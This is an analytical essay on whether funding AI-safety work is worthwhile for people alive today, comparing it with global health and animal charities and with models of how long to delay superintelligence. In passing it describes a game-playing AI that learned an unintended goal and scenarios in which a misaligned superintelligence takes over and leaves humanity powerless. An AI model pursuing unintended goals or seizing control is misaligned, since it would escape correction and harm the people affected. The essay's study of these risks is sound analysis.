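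A nearer date also rules out slow projects. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. It was a great success as a long-term investment, but it needed years to grow. A funder who believed Lifland and colleagues and started a similar programme today would expect the crucial period to arrive before most of its graduates entered the field.

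Coefficient Giving has a team preparing projects in case timelines are short, and has sped up approval for some grants, but Berger described its overall approach as diversified. He was willing to let AI spending grow slowly in 2026 if that allowed new organisations to expand in 2027 and 2028. This is sensible on Erdil's timeline, but on Kokotajlo's some of those organisations would be ready too late. The work that suits a 2027 timeline differs from the work that suits a 2040 one, so a funder has to spread money across timelines as well as moral views.

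Finally, more people are persuaded. Berger is the most relevant case, since he came from the health side of the organisation and now runs all of it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is another. He had argued for a year and a half that models were of limited use at work because they lacked basic learning abilities. By November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) was defending his new expectation of superintelligence by 2030. Neither had to change his mind about future generations. A person can accept the argument that AI is dangerous and still do nothing about it while the danger seems remote, so shorter timelines can lead more people to support the work even when they barely change its calculated benefit.

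### Sooner and more probable

Shorter timelines can bring a catastrophe closer without making it much more likely. Suppose that transformative AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it arrives. With Cotra's 80% chance of arrival by 2100, the risk for the century is 8%. If arrival by 2030 became certain, that risk would rise only to 10%. An average person's risk of living to see the catastrophe would rise more, from about 5% to nearly 10%, because fewer people would die of something else first. A longtermist counts an extinction in 2090 as almost as bad as one in 2030, so the earlier date by itself makes the risk only slightly worse.

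Shorter timelines may also be a reason to raise the 10%, since they leave safety researchers and governments less time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on course to make a superhuman researcher pursue the goals they intend, and should pause or slow down. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about this as well as about dates, and argued over how well the fairly good behaviour of current systems predicts the way much more powerful ones would treat people. Evidence on that question comes from studying how AI systems behave, not from longer time horizons on software tasks.

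Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly distinguished two conclusions that people were drawing from the study of Anthropic. The first is that AI will soon automate AI research completely, and the second is that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Davidson updated strongly towards the first but only moderately towards the second. More capable AI had clearly produced a lot more research labour, and the observed doubling of pace contradicted economists who expected a shortage of computing power to prevent any speed-up. But that shortage could still limit progress later, and some better algorithms may only appear when companies can train larger models.

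The forecasts also depend on what people do. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and its forecasters published it partly in the hope of bringing one about. A deliberate slowdown by governments and companies would push the date back and, if they used the extra years well, reduce the danger. A stall caused by a lack of money or chips would also push the date back, but the danger might be just as great when progress resumed.

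## Whether reducing AI risk is worth it for people alive today

The present-people case for reducing AI risk counts only benefits to people alive today. It depends on the probability of a catastrophe within their lifetimes, the harm it would do them, how much a dollar lowers that probability, and what the same dollar would achieve in its best alternative use. The last two matter because, even if an AI catastrophe would be terrible and might come soon, a donor could still do more good by buying bednets.

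Population statistics give a good idea of how much harm a catastrophe would do, and global health funders publish how much it costs them to save a year of life. Together these figures give a break-even point, the amount by which a given sum must lower the probability of catastrophe to do as much good as health spending. It is harder to judge whether AI work achieves that reduction.

### The break-even point

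Alexander made a calculation of this kind in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, while looking for cases in which longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would disagree. He imagined a choice between certainly saving a billion people from poverty and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who counts only the living should be indifferent, while a longtermist should much prefer to prevent the war. But Alexander had to invent the option of saving a billion people with certainty to make the example work. At real prices, he wrote, a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for about $30 million. He thought longtermists could probably reduce the risk by much more with that money, and that nobody can reliably calculate probabilities so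 small.

Years of life are a better measure than lives because GiveWell's charities mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) puts their average remaining life expectancy at roughly 40 years. If a catastrophe killed everyone now, they would lose about 3.3 × 10¹¹ years of life.

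Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) provides a benchmark for the cost of a year of healthy life. Since July 2026, the organisation's funding bar for global health has been one year of healthy life per $100. Before that, it was one year per $50 or so. A funding bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which a funder will still make a grant, so it describes what the last dollar spent on health achieves, which is what a funder would give up by spending that dollar on AI instead.

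If each healthy year costs $100, $1 billion buys ten million of them. Spending that money on AI risk instead breaks even if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by *H*/(*N* × *L*), where *N* is the number of people, *L* is the years each has left and *H* is the healthy years the money would otherwise buy. Here that is ten million divided by 3.3 × 10¹¹, or about 0.003 percentage points (1 in 33,000). Alexander's figures imply almost the same threshold for $1 billion.

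| Assumptions | Cut in risk that $1 billion must achieve (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies now, losing 40 years each; $100 bar | 0.003 |
| The same, with the earlier $50 bar | 0.006 |
| Catastrophe in 15 years, costing 31 years per person | 0.004 |
| Catastrophe in 30 years, costing 19 years per person | 0.006 |
| Catastrophe in 30 years, with the $50 bar | 0.013 |
| Catastrophe now that kills half of humanity | 0.006 |
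| Safe AI would have given each person 1,400 more years | 0.0001 |

Ordinary changes to the inputs move the threshold by a factor of about four at most. The last row instead uses Bostrom's supposition that superintelligence, if it goes well, would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, so averting a catastrophe would save 35 times as much life. But delaying superintelligence would also mean many deaths it could have prevented, since about 170,000 people die every day, so the assumption helps the case for safety research much more than the case for slowing AI down. Near-termist funders have tried to avoid this kind of speculation, and the case for reducing AI risk is more convincing if it works with ordinary lifespans.

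### What $1 billion might achieve

Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made one of the first detailed estimates of what reducing existential risk is worth to people alive today. He was testing the common belief that this work is worthless unless it is a loss when future people never exist. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction from all causes over the century, spread evenly at 0.01% a year, and that spending $1 billion in one year would lower that year's risk by a hundredth. He also assumed that extinction would take an average of 32.5 years of life from each of 7.6 billion people. His model gave a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

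The mean cost is somewhat higher than Lewis's inputs imply. He calculated that $1 billion would save about 330,000 years of life in expectation, or about $3,000 per year of life. The mean is presumably higher because it averages the costs from separate runs of the model, including runs in which the money achieves very little. By either figure, the work is between 30 and 90 times less cost-effective than Coefficient Giving's current bar requires. Lewis concluded that on a person-affecting view, reducing existential risk is "good but not the best". It compared well with extra healthcare spending in rich countries but badly with the best global health charities.

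Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, replied with a far more favourable estimate for AI. He supposed that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion of research would lower that risk by a hundredth. The research would then save eight million people in expectation, at $125 each. He added that he was probably not quite that optimistic. In his example, $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.0001 percentage points in Lewis's simplest case. A factor of ten in that thousandfold difference comes from Wiblin's higher estimate of the risk. The remaining factor of 100 comes from how long the protection lasts, because Lewis assumes that $1 billion reduces the risk for only one year of the century, while Wiblin assumes that it reduces the risk over the whole period.

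AI safety work includes both kinds. Companies could use a reliable method of aligning AI systems in every later model, but paying people to watch those systems for dangerous behaviour helps only while the funding continues. Lewis's assumption that risk is spread evenly also seems odd for AI. If the risk is 10% and falls within the next 20 years, a year's share of it is 0.5%, which is 50 times his figure. With everything else in his simplest case unchanged, a year of life costs about $81, which meets the current health bar but would not have met the earlier one. A nearer danger by itself greatly raises the value of a year of protection, though it only modestly changes how much life a catastrophe would take.

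In 2022 Eli Lifland, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used the calculation differently, to argue that making existential risk a clear priority may require caring about future people. He took a guess from 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by a hundredth, and assumed that the spending would have to continue for 30 years. With a 10% risk, this came to $375 for each life saved, against $4,500 for bednets. But the inputs were so rough that he treated differences of one or two orders of magnitude as approximate ties, including this twelvefold one. His rough figure for animal welfare was also close to the one for AI, at $450 for the equivalent of a human life.

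Lifland thought Alexander had too quickly claimed that $30 million could do much better than a one-in-a-million cut in risk. At that break-even rate, a cut of 0.01 percentage points would cost $3 billion. A proposed fund for reducing existential risk hoped to achieve the same cut for between $100 million and $1 billion, so the break-even cost was only three times the upper end of what specialists were aiming for. Alexander replied that his own concern rested on an intuition that human extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths. That intuition is common, but it goes beyond the argument based on people alive today.

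In 2023, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, studied a slightly wider version of this question. She counted everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years, which is easier to forecast than the far future. She modelled twelve imaginary projects costing $100 million each, which differed in their chance of having any effect, their chance of making things worse, and how much they would reduce the risk if they worked. Three appear below beside her estimates for bednets and for campaigns to free hens from cages.

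| What the money pays for | Average cut in existential risk per $1 billion (percentage points) | Healthy years, in human terms, per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious project: 20% chance of any effect, and 45% of effects harmful | 0.002 | 13 |
| Bednets | – | 19 |
| Hen campaigns, with low moral weights for hens | – | 73 |
| Fairly reliable project with a modest effect | 0.016 | 188 |
| Fairly reliable project with a large effect | 0.072 | 844 |
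| Hen campaigns, with weights near Rethink Priorities' own | – | 1,132 |

The cautious project would meet Coefficient Giving's current bar of ten healthy years per $1,000, but not the earlier one. Duffy found that a project has to cut the risk by about 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion to be ten times as good as bednets. Only the projects she considered implausible were more than a hundred times as good as bednets.

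She also considered funders who especially dislike wasting money or causing harm. Even a slight aversion made projects with a 45% chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing, but projects that were very likely to help stayed worthwhile. A funder who instead wants above all to avoid the worst outcomes for the world should value work on AI risk more.

### The price a government would pay

Governments spend far more than charities to save a life, so AI work can pass a government's cost-benefit test much more easily than a charity's. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied standard American cost-benefit analysis to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They started from the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale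 nuclear war. Combined and spread evenly over the century, these give a risk of about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, out of a world population below nine billion, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They projected that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even if future generations count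 for nothing. With what they regard as better assumptions, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis is good evidence that the United States spends too little on preventing catastrophes, but weaker evidence that it spends too little on reducing AI risk. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they list, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Nearly all the rest is for defences against pandemics, which they think would be worth buying just to prevent another Covid-19.

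Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, looked at AI alone. He modelled a person who cares only about their own life and must choose between consuming now and spending to reduce a single risk of extinction ten years away. An American's remaining life, valued at $10 million, is worth about 180 years of average consumption, so even a 1% chance of losing it is serious. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it cannot be removed, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

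Jones then varied the inputs across ten million simulations, still giving no weight to future generations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Spending is worthwhile only if the product of three numbers is greater than one: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6, and a selfish person should spend nothing. The same would be true if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

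Neither result means that a philanthropist should move money from bednets to AI. Shulman and Thornley's conservative figures imply a cost of about $80,000 per life saved worldwide, some 18 times GiveWell's. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP, around $28 trillion, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. That is about 0.00001 points per $1 billion, roughly 1/300 of what is needed to break even with health spending. Enormous spending is still worthwhile in his model because the money would otherwise go to consumption by people who are already rich. In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley value a year of healthy life at $100,000, a thousand times what it costs Coefficient Giving to provide one.

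Taxpayers have a strong case for funding AI safety work for the sake of people alive today, even if that work is inefficient. Donors who would otherwise fund the best health charities need much better evidence of how large the risk is and how much their money would reduce it.

### Disagreement about the risk

The case that reducing AI risk is worth it for people alive today depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, and estimates of that probability vary widely. In the survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes another survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years anywhere from one in 100 billion to one in ten.

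The gap between forecasters and specialists is smaller. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events a few months or years ahead, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for AI specialists was 3%. Months of argument did little to bring the groups together. Checking shorter-term predictions hasn't helped much in deciding whom to trust either, because accuracy on those has shown no meaningful relationship with people's estimates of long-term risk.

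| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Whose estimate | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove at the $100 bar | At the $50 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumption | 3% | 6% |
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 3% | Median AI specialist in the tournament | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | Ord | 0.03% | 0.06% |

Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk. If they are right, AI work narrowly passes the current health bar on the superforecasters' estimate but fails the earlier one. It would fail both if much of the risk came late in the century, when many people alive today will have died. On the specialists' estimate, it passes the current bar about ten times over. Where a near-termist donor should give can therefore depend on which group they believe.

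Thorstad points out that a later disaster may end humanity anyway. This is a serious problem for the longtermist calculation, but it hardly affects the case based on people alive today, who would get most of the benefit even if civilisation lasted only another 40 years or so.

Thorstad has also argued that the evidence offered for leading risk estimates falls well short of supporting them, and this does affect the case for people alive today. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) presents the most dramatic version of this worry. Suppose someone lists many possible threats to humanity, estimates the probability of each with a large random error, and ranks them. The top threat probably ranks first partly because its probability was overestimated. In titotal's simulations, this "optimizer's curse" inflated the top estimate by a median factor of more than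 50,000, though titotal called the figure highly uncertain. Dividing Ord's 10% by 50,000 gives 0.0002%, which is below the break-even point. At that probability, health spending would do more good even if $1 billion removed the risk completely.

The factor is so large because the model assumes that estimates miss the truth by many orders of magnitude, and that only the estimate itself distinguishes the top threat from the others. The first assumption is not absurd, given how much experts disagree. But the second leaves out independent evidence for part of the argument about AI. Shulman and Thornley describe an AI that researchers trained to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI kept playing skilfully but went to the right instead of to the coin. It had learned a goal that its designers didn't intend, and people worry that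 more powerful systems will do the same. This example doesn't show whether the risk is 1% or 10%, but it is a reason to doubt that AI reached the top of the list through random error alone.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on such forecasts at all, noting that they don't worry much about alien invasions. Shulman and Thornley argue that the estimates often don't need to be accurate, as long as the risk exceeds some low value. This works well for governments, whose threshold is very low, but less well for donors, whose threshold lies between two serious estimates. Even a donor who rejects every forecast still has to decide where to give, and choosing bednets makes sense only if they think, at least roughly, that $1 billion for AI safety would lower the risk by less than 0.003 percentage points.

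### No measured effect per dollar

Nobody has measured how much any grant reduced the probability of an AI catastrophe, and no randomised trial could do so, because such a catastrophe would happen at most once. Health funders can draw on trials. For example, Coefficient Giving supports a programme that gives the antibiotic azithromycin to infants in Burkina Faso, and in a large randomised trial, mass treatment with the drug cut child mortality by about 14%.

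The estimates above rest on guesses. Lewis took his 1% reduction from a study of biological risks. Lifland used a number that 80,000 Hours had published several years earlier, and wasn't sure whether it referred to a relative or an absolute reduction. His range for existential risk work in general came from what grantmakers said they were willing to pay, which, as a reader told him, doesn't show that they could reduce risk at that price. Another early model assumed that 10,000 researchers working for ten years would cut existential risk by one percentage point, which implied a cost of £2 per healthy year. One of its creators commented on Lewis's post that the figure should have been at least ten to a hundred times higher and that the assumption was "just pulled from the air".

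Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to picture a huge number of worlds that match ours in everything we know but differ in the things we are unsure of. They claim that their measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. This framing makes the figure sound modest, and the break-even point for $1 billion of AI spending, one world in 33,000, sound even more so. But it only makes the claim easier to imagine. People can't intuitively distinguish one in 33,000 from one in three million, and the spending decision depends on that difference.

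A better reply is that a donor who doesn't know the effect can average over the possible ones. Suppose there is a 90% chance that $1 billion achieves nothing and a 10% chance that it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The expected cut is 0.01 points, more than three times the current threshold. The whole case can therefore rest on a few optimistic possibilities, which some people find reasonable and others find suspicious. The average must also include possible harm. Lifland thought it unclear whether past AI safety work, apart from attracting people to the field, had done more good than harm. If the $1 billion also had a 10% chance of raising the risk by 0.1 points, its expected benefit would be zero.

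Funders can use experiments on current models to rule out the most wasteful grants, but they can't convert the results into years of life saved. A health economist and an AI grantmaker can therefore agree on every observable result of a project and still make estimates of its value that differ by a factor of 100.

### Better uses of the same dollar

Hen welfare campaigns set a higher bar for AI spending than health programs do. With moral weights near Rethink Priorities' own, hen campaigns produce the equivalent of 1,132 healthy human years for every $1,000. To match that for people alive today, $1 billion of AI spending would have to cut the risk by about 0.35 percentage points, more than a hundred times the health threshold and over three times Wiblin's optimistic guess. With low weights for hens, the threshold falls to about 0.02 points, and Lifland's figures for AI would narrowly meet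 it. The comparison doesn't matter to a near-termist who gives farm animals no weight, but one who gives them substantial weight has good reason to fund hen campaigns before AI safety.

Under the strictest present-focused view, which counts only beings alive today, the hen campaigns have almost no value. Farmed chickens live between about 40 days and two years, and farmers who give up cages usually do so for the next flock instead of moving the birds they have, so nearly all the hens that benefit from a donation haven't hatched when the donor makes it. The same view excludes children who will be born next year and sleep under a bednet. Few people hold this view. Most near-termists care about whoever will be around in the next few decades, which includes the hens, the children who will sleep under bednets, and the children whom an AI catastrophe would kill.

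Counting animals could even reverse the argument for preventing extinction. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues that animals are so numerous that they probably dominate the world's total welfare, and that their lives are probably bad on average. On that view, a disaster that ended all life would be good for the beings now alive. This conclusion depends on extremely uncertain judgements about wild animals. A catastrophe that killed only humans would end factory farming but might also let wild populations grow. Lewis, who heard the same objection, replied that it was not clear even whether the effect would be good or bad. He was arguing only that existential risk work keeps some value on one popular view of population ethics.

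In *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, Tom Barnes guessed that improving the welfare of farm animals does more for present beings than trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, which he considered pretty intractable. He said he hadn't done the numbers. He also asked why effective altruists would still donate to health and animal charities if preventing catastrophes were the better option for the present generation.

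A staff member of the Effective Institutions Project, which advises donors, replied that its own rough estimates favoured preventing catastrophes, even counting only the next ten years. The estimates left out animals, and acting on them meant accepting very wide uncertainty. The staff member also suggested that people often misremember what GiveWell has shown. GiveWell looked for the best charities among those with strong evidence and chose global health, but it did not show that global health is better than everything with weaker evidence. Donors who insist on knowing that their money helped somebody can therefore reasonably choose bednets, even if they suspect that AI safety has the higher expected value.

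Another answer to Barnes's question is that the best option changes as spending grows. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, replying to Lifland, guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk would be very cost-effective. But he expected tens or even hundreds of billions to follow over the coming decades, with returns 10 to 100 times lower. On Wiblin's estimate, AI safety is about 33 times as cost-effective as the current health bar requires, so a hundredfold fall in returns would leave it well below that bar. People who care only about the present generation could therefore support a large increase in AI safety spending and then want to stop, while longtermists, who also count future generations, should want to continue for much longer.

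## Where present-focused and future-focused reasons recommend different AI work

People who care only about the present generation and people who also care about all future generations can agree to spend more on AI safety but disagree about what to fund. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, however, Scott Alexander wrote that longtermism does sometimes reach conclusions that "thoughtful short-termism" doesn't, "but pretty rarely, in ways that rarely affect real practice". The convergence claim is that both moral positions support roughly the same AI work at present.

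Present-focused and future-focused reasons might recommend the same AI work because an AI system that killed everyone in 2035 would be a disaster on either view. If few people are trying to prevent it, both sides can find good projects that nobody has funded. One reader of Alexander's essay was still suspicious, arguing that adding all future generations to the people one cares about is an enormous change in values, and that it would be odd if this left one's priorities unchanged. The claim that both views recommend the same work looks strongest when a single event threatens everyone alive and all future generations, and weaker when the choice is about how many people survive a disaster, what kind of world the survivors live in, how soon advanced AI arrives, or whether the beneficiaries exist yet.

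### Killing nearly everyone and killing everyone

Tom Barnes's first objection to replacing "longtermism" with "global catastrophic risks" was that the newer label mostly fails to capture Parfit's distinction between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. The distinction matters enormously to a longtermist if the survivors of the smaller disaster would recover, but very little to someone who considers only people alive today.

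Counting future lives can reverse the ranking of two projects. Suppose one grant lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills half of humanity by one percentage point, and another lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills everybody by 0.1 percentage points. In expectation, the first saves 41 million people now alive and the second about eight million, so a present-focused donor should prefer the first by five to one. But on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, the second grant also protects 100 billion future lives in expectation. The first would protect as many only if humanity had a one in ten chance of never recovering from the loss of half its population.

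People who replied to Barnes disagreed about recovery and about how likely each kind of disaster is. One thought catastrophes with many survivors might be many orders of magnitude more likely than extinction, because a virus deadly enough to kill everyone would probably burn out before it reached bunkers, remote villages and Antarctica. Another answered that a few thousand survivors would be vulnerable to other threats for a long time, so a disaster could destroy humanity's potential without killing everyone. A third thought effective altruists were far too confident about what would follow a collapse. If the last two are right, longtermists also have strong reasons to prevent disasters that leave survivors, and the two stances differ less.

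The difference between killing 99% and 100% of people matters less for AI takeover than for pandemics, since an AI system that aimed at human extinction could search for the survivors. But a takeover might not kill anyone. Bostrom notes that it is far from certain that everyone would die if somebody deployed a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. If such a system left people comfortable but powerless, they might live as long as they would have otherwise, or longer. A longtermist could still consider this an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost control of its future. A present-focused funder therefore has more reason to pay for research on making misaligned AI systems spare people, while a longtermist has more reason to concentrate on preventing takeover.

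### Survival and the quality of the future

Barnes's second complaint was that a catastrophe-focused label doesn't distinguish a future in which humanity survives and achieves 1% of its potential from one in which it achieves nearly all of it. Preventing extinction might move the world from 0% to 1%, but going from 1% to 100% would be worth 99 times as much.

MacAskill worked this out more fully in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), which opens a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought. He separated "Surviving" (avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment) from "Flourishing" (how good the future is if humanity avoids them). Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but a surviving civilisation would be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage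 points, but the future would still have only 10% of the best feasible value, so the expected gain would be 2% of that value. Making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would add 90% of that value in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, an expected gain of 72%. On these numbers, the second gain is 36 times larger, and improving the future from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk.

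MacAskill added that a world that only just avoids extinction is likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable, so the futures made possible by work on survival may be worse than average. He also expected work on flourishing to be more neglected than work on survival, since most people care much more about a threat to their own families than about whether the distant future is as good as possible.

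This result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If a surviving civilisation would be 90% as good as the best feasible one, removing the risk gains 18% and perfecting the future gains only 8%. The size of a problem is also a poor guide to what a dollar achieves. Even if perfecting the future would gain 36 times as much as removing the risk, a grant for flourishing is better only if the share of its problem it solves is more than one thirty-sixth of the share a survival grant solves. Nobody has measured either share. MacAskill regarded this as the strongest objection, and claimed only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark of priority".

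Someone who counts only present people has much less reason to try to raise the future from 10% to 100% of its possible value. MacAskill wrote that a future could be wonderful by today's standards and still fall radically short of what is possible. The people who lived to see it would have little to complain about. MacAskill, one of longtermism's main defenders, acknowledged that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival, so he expects the two stances to differ on this choice.

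The practical difference is smaller than the theoretical one because some of the work he proposed would help both groups. He wanted to stop a few people from using AI to concentrate power, and anyone who might live under a dictatorship can support that. He also wanted advanced AI to accept correction and to have good, reflective values. But other proposals, such as better rules for dividing up space, offer little to people who will die before anyone settles there.

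*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the objection that longtermists can put off much of this work because many of the problems will arise only after superintelligence exists. If the superintelligence is badly misaligned, preparation will have been pointless, and if it is aligned, people can ask it for solutions. On this view, alignment is the only problem to work on now, so present-focused and future-focused reasons would again recommend the same work. The objection is fairly persuasive for space law, which could probably wait, but much less so for concentrated power, because a dictator who controlled an aligned superintelligence would not ask it for ways to give up power.

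### Growth, longer lives and the risk of extinction

The two stances may disagree most about speed. A longtermist can accept a delay in the benefits of advanced AI that many people now alive would not live through. Bostrom made this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary, notes that the person-affecting perspective favours speed because present people may die within the century and advanced technology might save them.

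The economist Charles Jones built a model of the choice before he studied spending on AI safety. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposed that using advanced AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year, but that each year of use also carries a 1% chance of killing everybody. Society should carry on as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*,

where *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States *v* is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The ratio of growth to risk is 10, so it is worth starting. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. They should stop when it reaches 10.

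How soon that happens depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should use the AI for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. Jones also considered a faster decline, which economists call a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start. Jones said he made up the two risk figures for illustration.

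In this model, caring more about the future doesn't change any of these answers, because the number of people and society's discount rate both cancel out of the condition. Later generations would lose everything in an extinction, but they would also enjoy the growth, so giving them more weight increases the losses and the benefits equally.

The stances give different answers in Jones's second model, in which AI can also extend lives. Society decides once whether to adopt AI and, if it does, faces the whole risk of extinction immediately. In the most optimistic version, success brings infinite consumption. It may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. Jones's calculation includes people born later, but the rows with ordinary discounting also describe someone who counts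 only their own life and discounts it by 1% a year.

| Risk aversion | Weight on the future | Highest acceptable risk, no medical benefit | Highest acceptable risk, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary discounting | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 2 | Much more weight | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | Ordinary discounting | 2.6% | 26.9% |
| 3 | Much more weight | 0.9% | 91.0% |

Even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because this much risk aversion puts a ceiling on the wellbeing that consumption can provide. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a later growth model, similarly finds very little tolerance for extinction risk once the risk-aversion coefficient is above 1, however fast AI makes the economy grow. Longer lives don't run into that ceiling. A person weighing one risk of death against another cares about the total, so a large cut in the ordinary death rate can compensate for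 a large one-off danger.

Someone who gives the future more weight is more cautious if AI brings no medical benefits, but should accept a 91% risk if it does. This is because every later generation also lives longer, and since the birth rate stays the same, the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example from Jones, a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. The population eventually doubles, so someone who adds up all welfare without discounting should accept a risk of up to 50%.

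If waiting makes AI safer, longtermists should prefer to wait, because they lose little if people start living to 200 a few decades later. This model doesn't show that they should hurry, because it assumes society must take the gamble now or give up the benefits for good. Jones himself pointed out that delay might be best for as long as the risk can still fall. He also treated a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each gives an individual a 10% chance of dying. Parfit and most longtermists would reject that equivalence, and Jones noted that many people instinctively reject it too, which could justify accepting less risk.

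### How long to wait

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers the option of waiting and counts only effects on people who already exist. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. If people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, that chance must be below 33%.

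Those limits compare launching now with never launching. If safety research keeps reducing the danger, it may be better to wait, but people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe if the launch is today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

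For example, suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts it by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die each year under Bostrom's assumptions, and 80% of them would have benefited from an immediate launch, so the loss from waiting almost exactly equals the gain. The best delay is only eight months, when the risk is still nearly 19%.

A longtermist can use the same formula but replace the death rate with the annual chance that something other than AI ends civilisation, which matters more to them during the delay than the number of individuals who die. The last row of the table is for a chance of 0.1% a year, assuming an aligned superintelligence would remove it. In every row, safety work reduces the risk from AI by a tenth each year.

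| What counts | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present people's years of life | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | No delay | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | No delay | No delay | 7 years | 11 years |
| Also, each extra year of life matters less | No delay | 1.1 years | 8 years | 12 years |
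| The survival of civilisation | 16 years | 29 years | 38 years | 42 years |

With an initial risk of 20%, the longtermist waits 29 years and launches when the risk has fallen to just under 1%. More than two billion of the people now alive would have died by then. The 29-year figure is rough, because the best delay would be eight years if other dangers posed a 1% annual risk to civilisation, and safety research might not keep improving at the same rate for decades. But the difference between the rows is large, and it affects one of the main decisions about AI, which is whether to slow it down and for how long.

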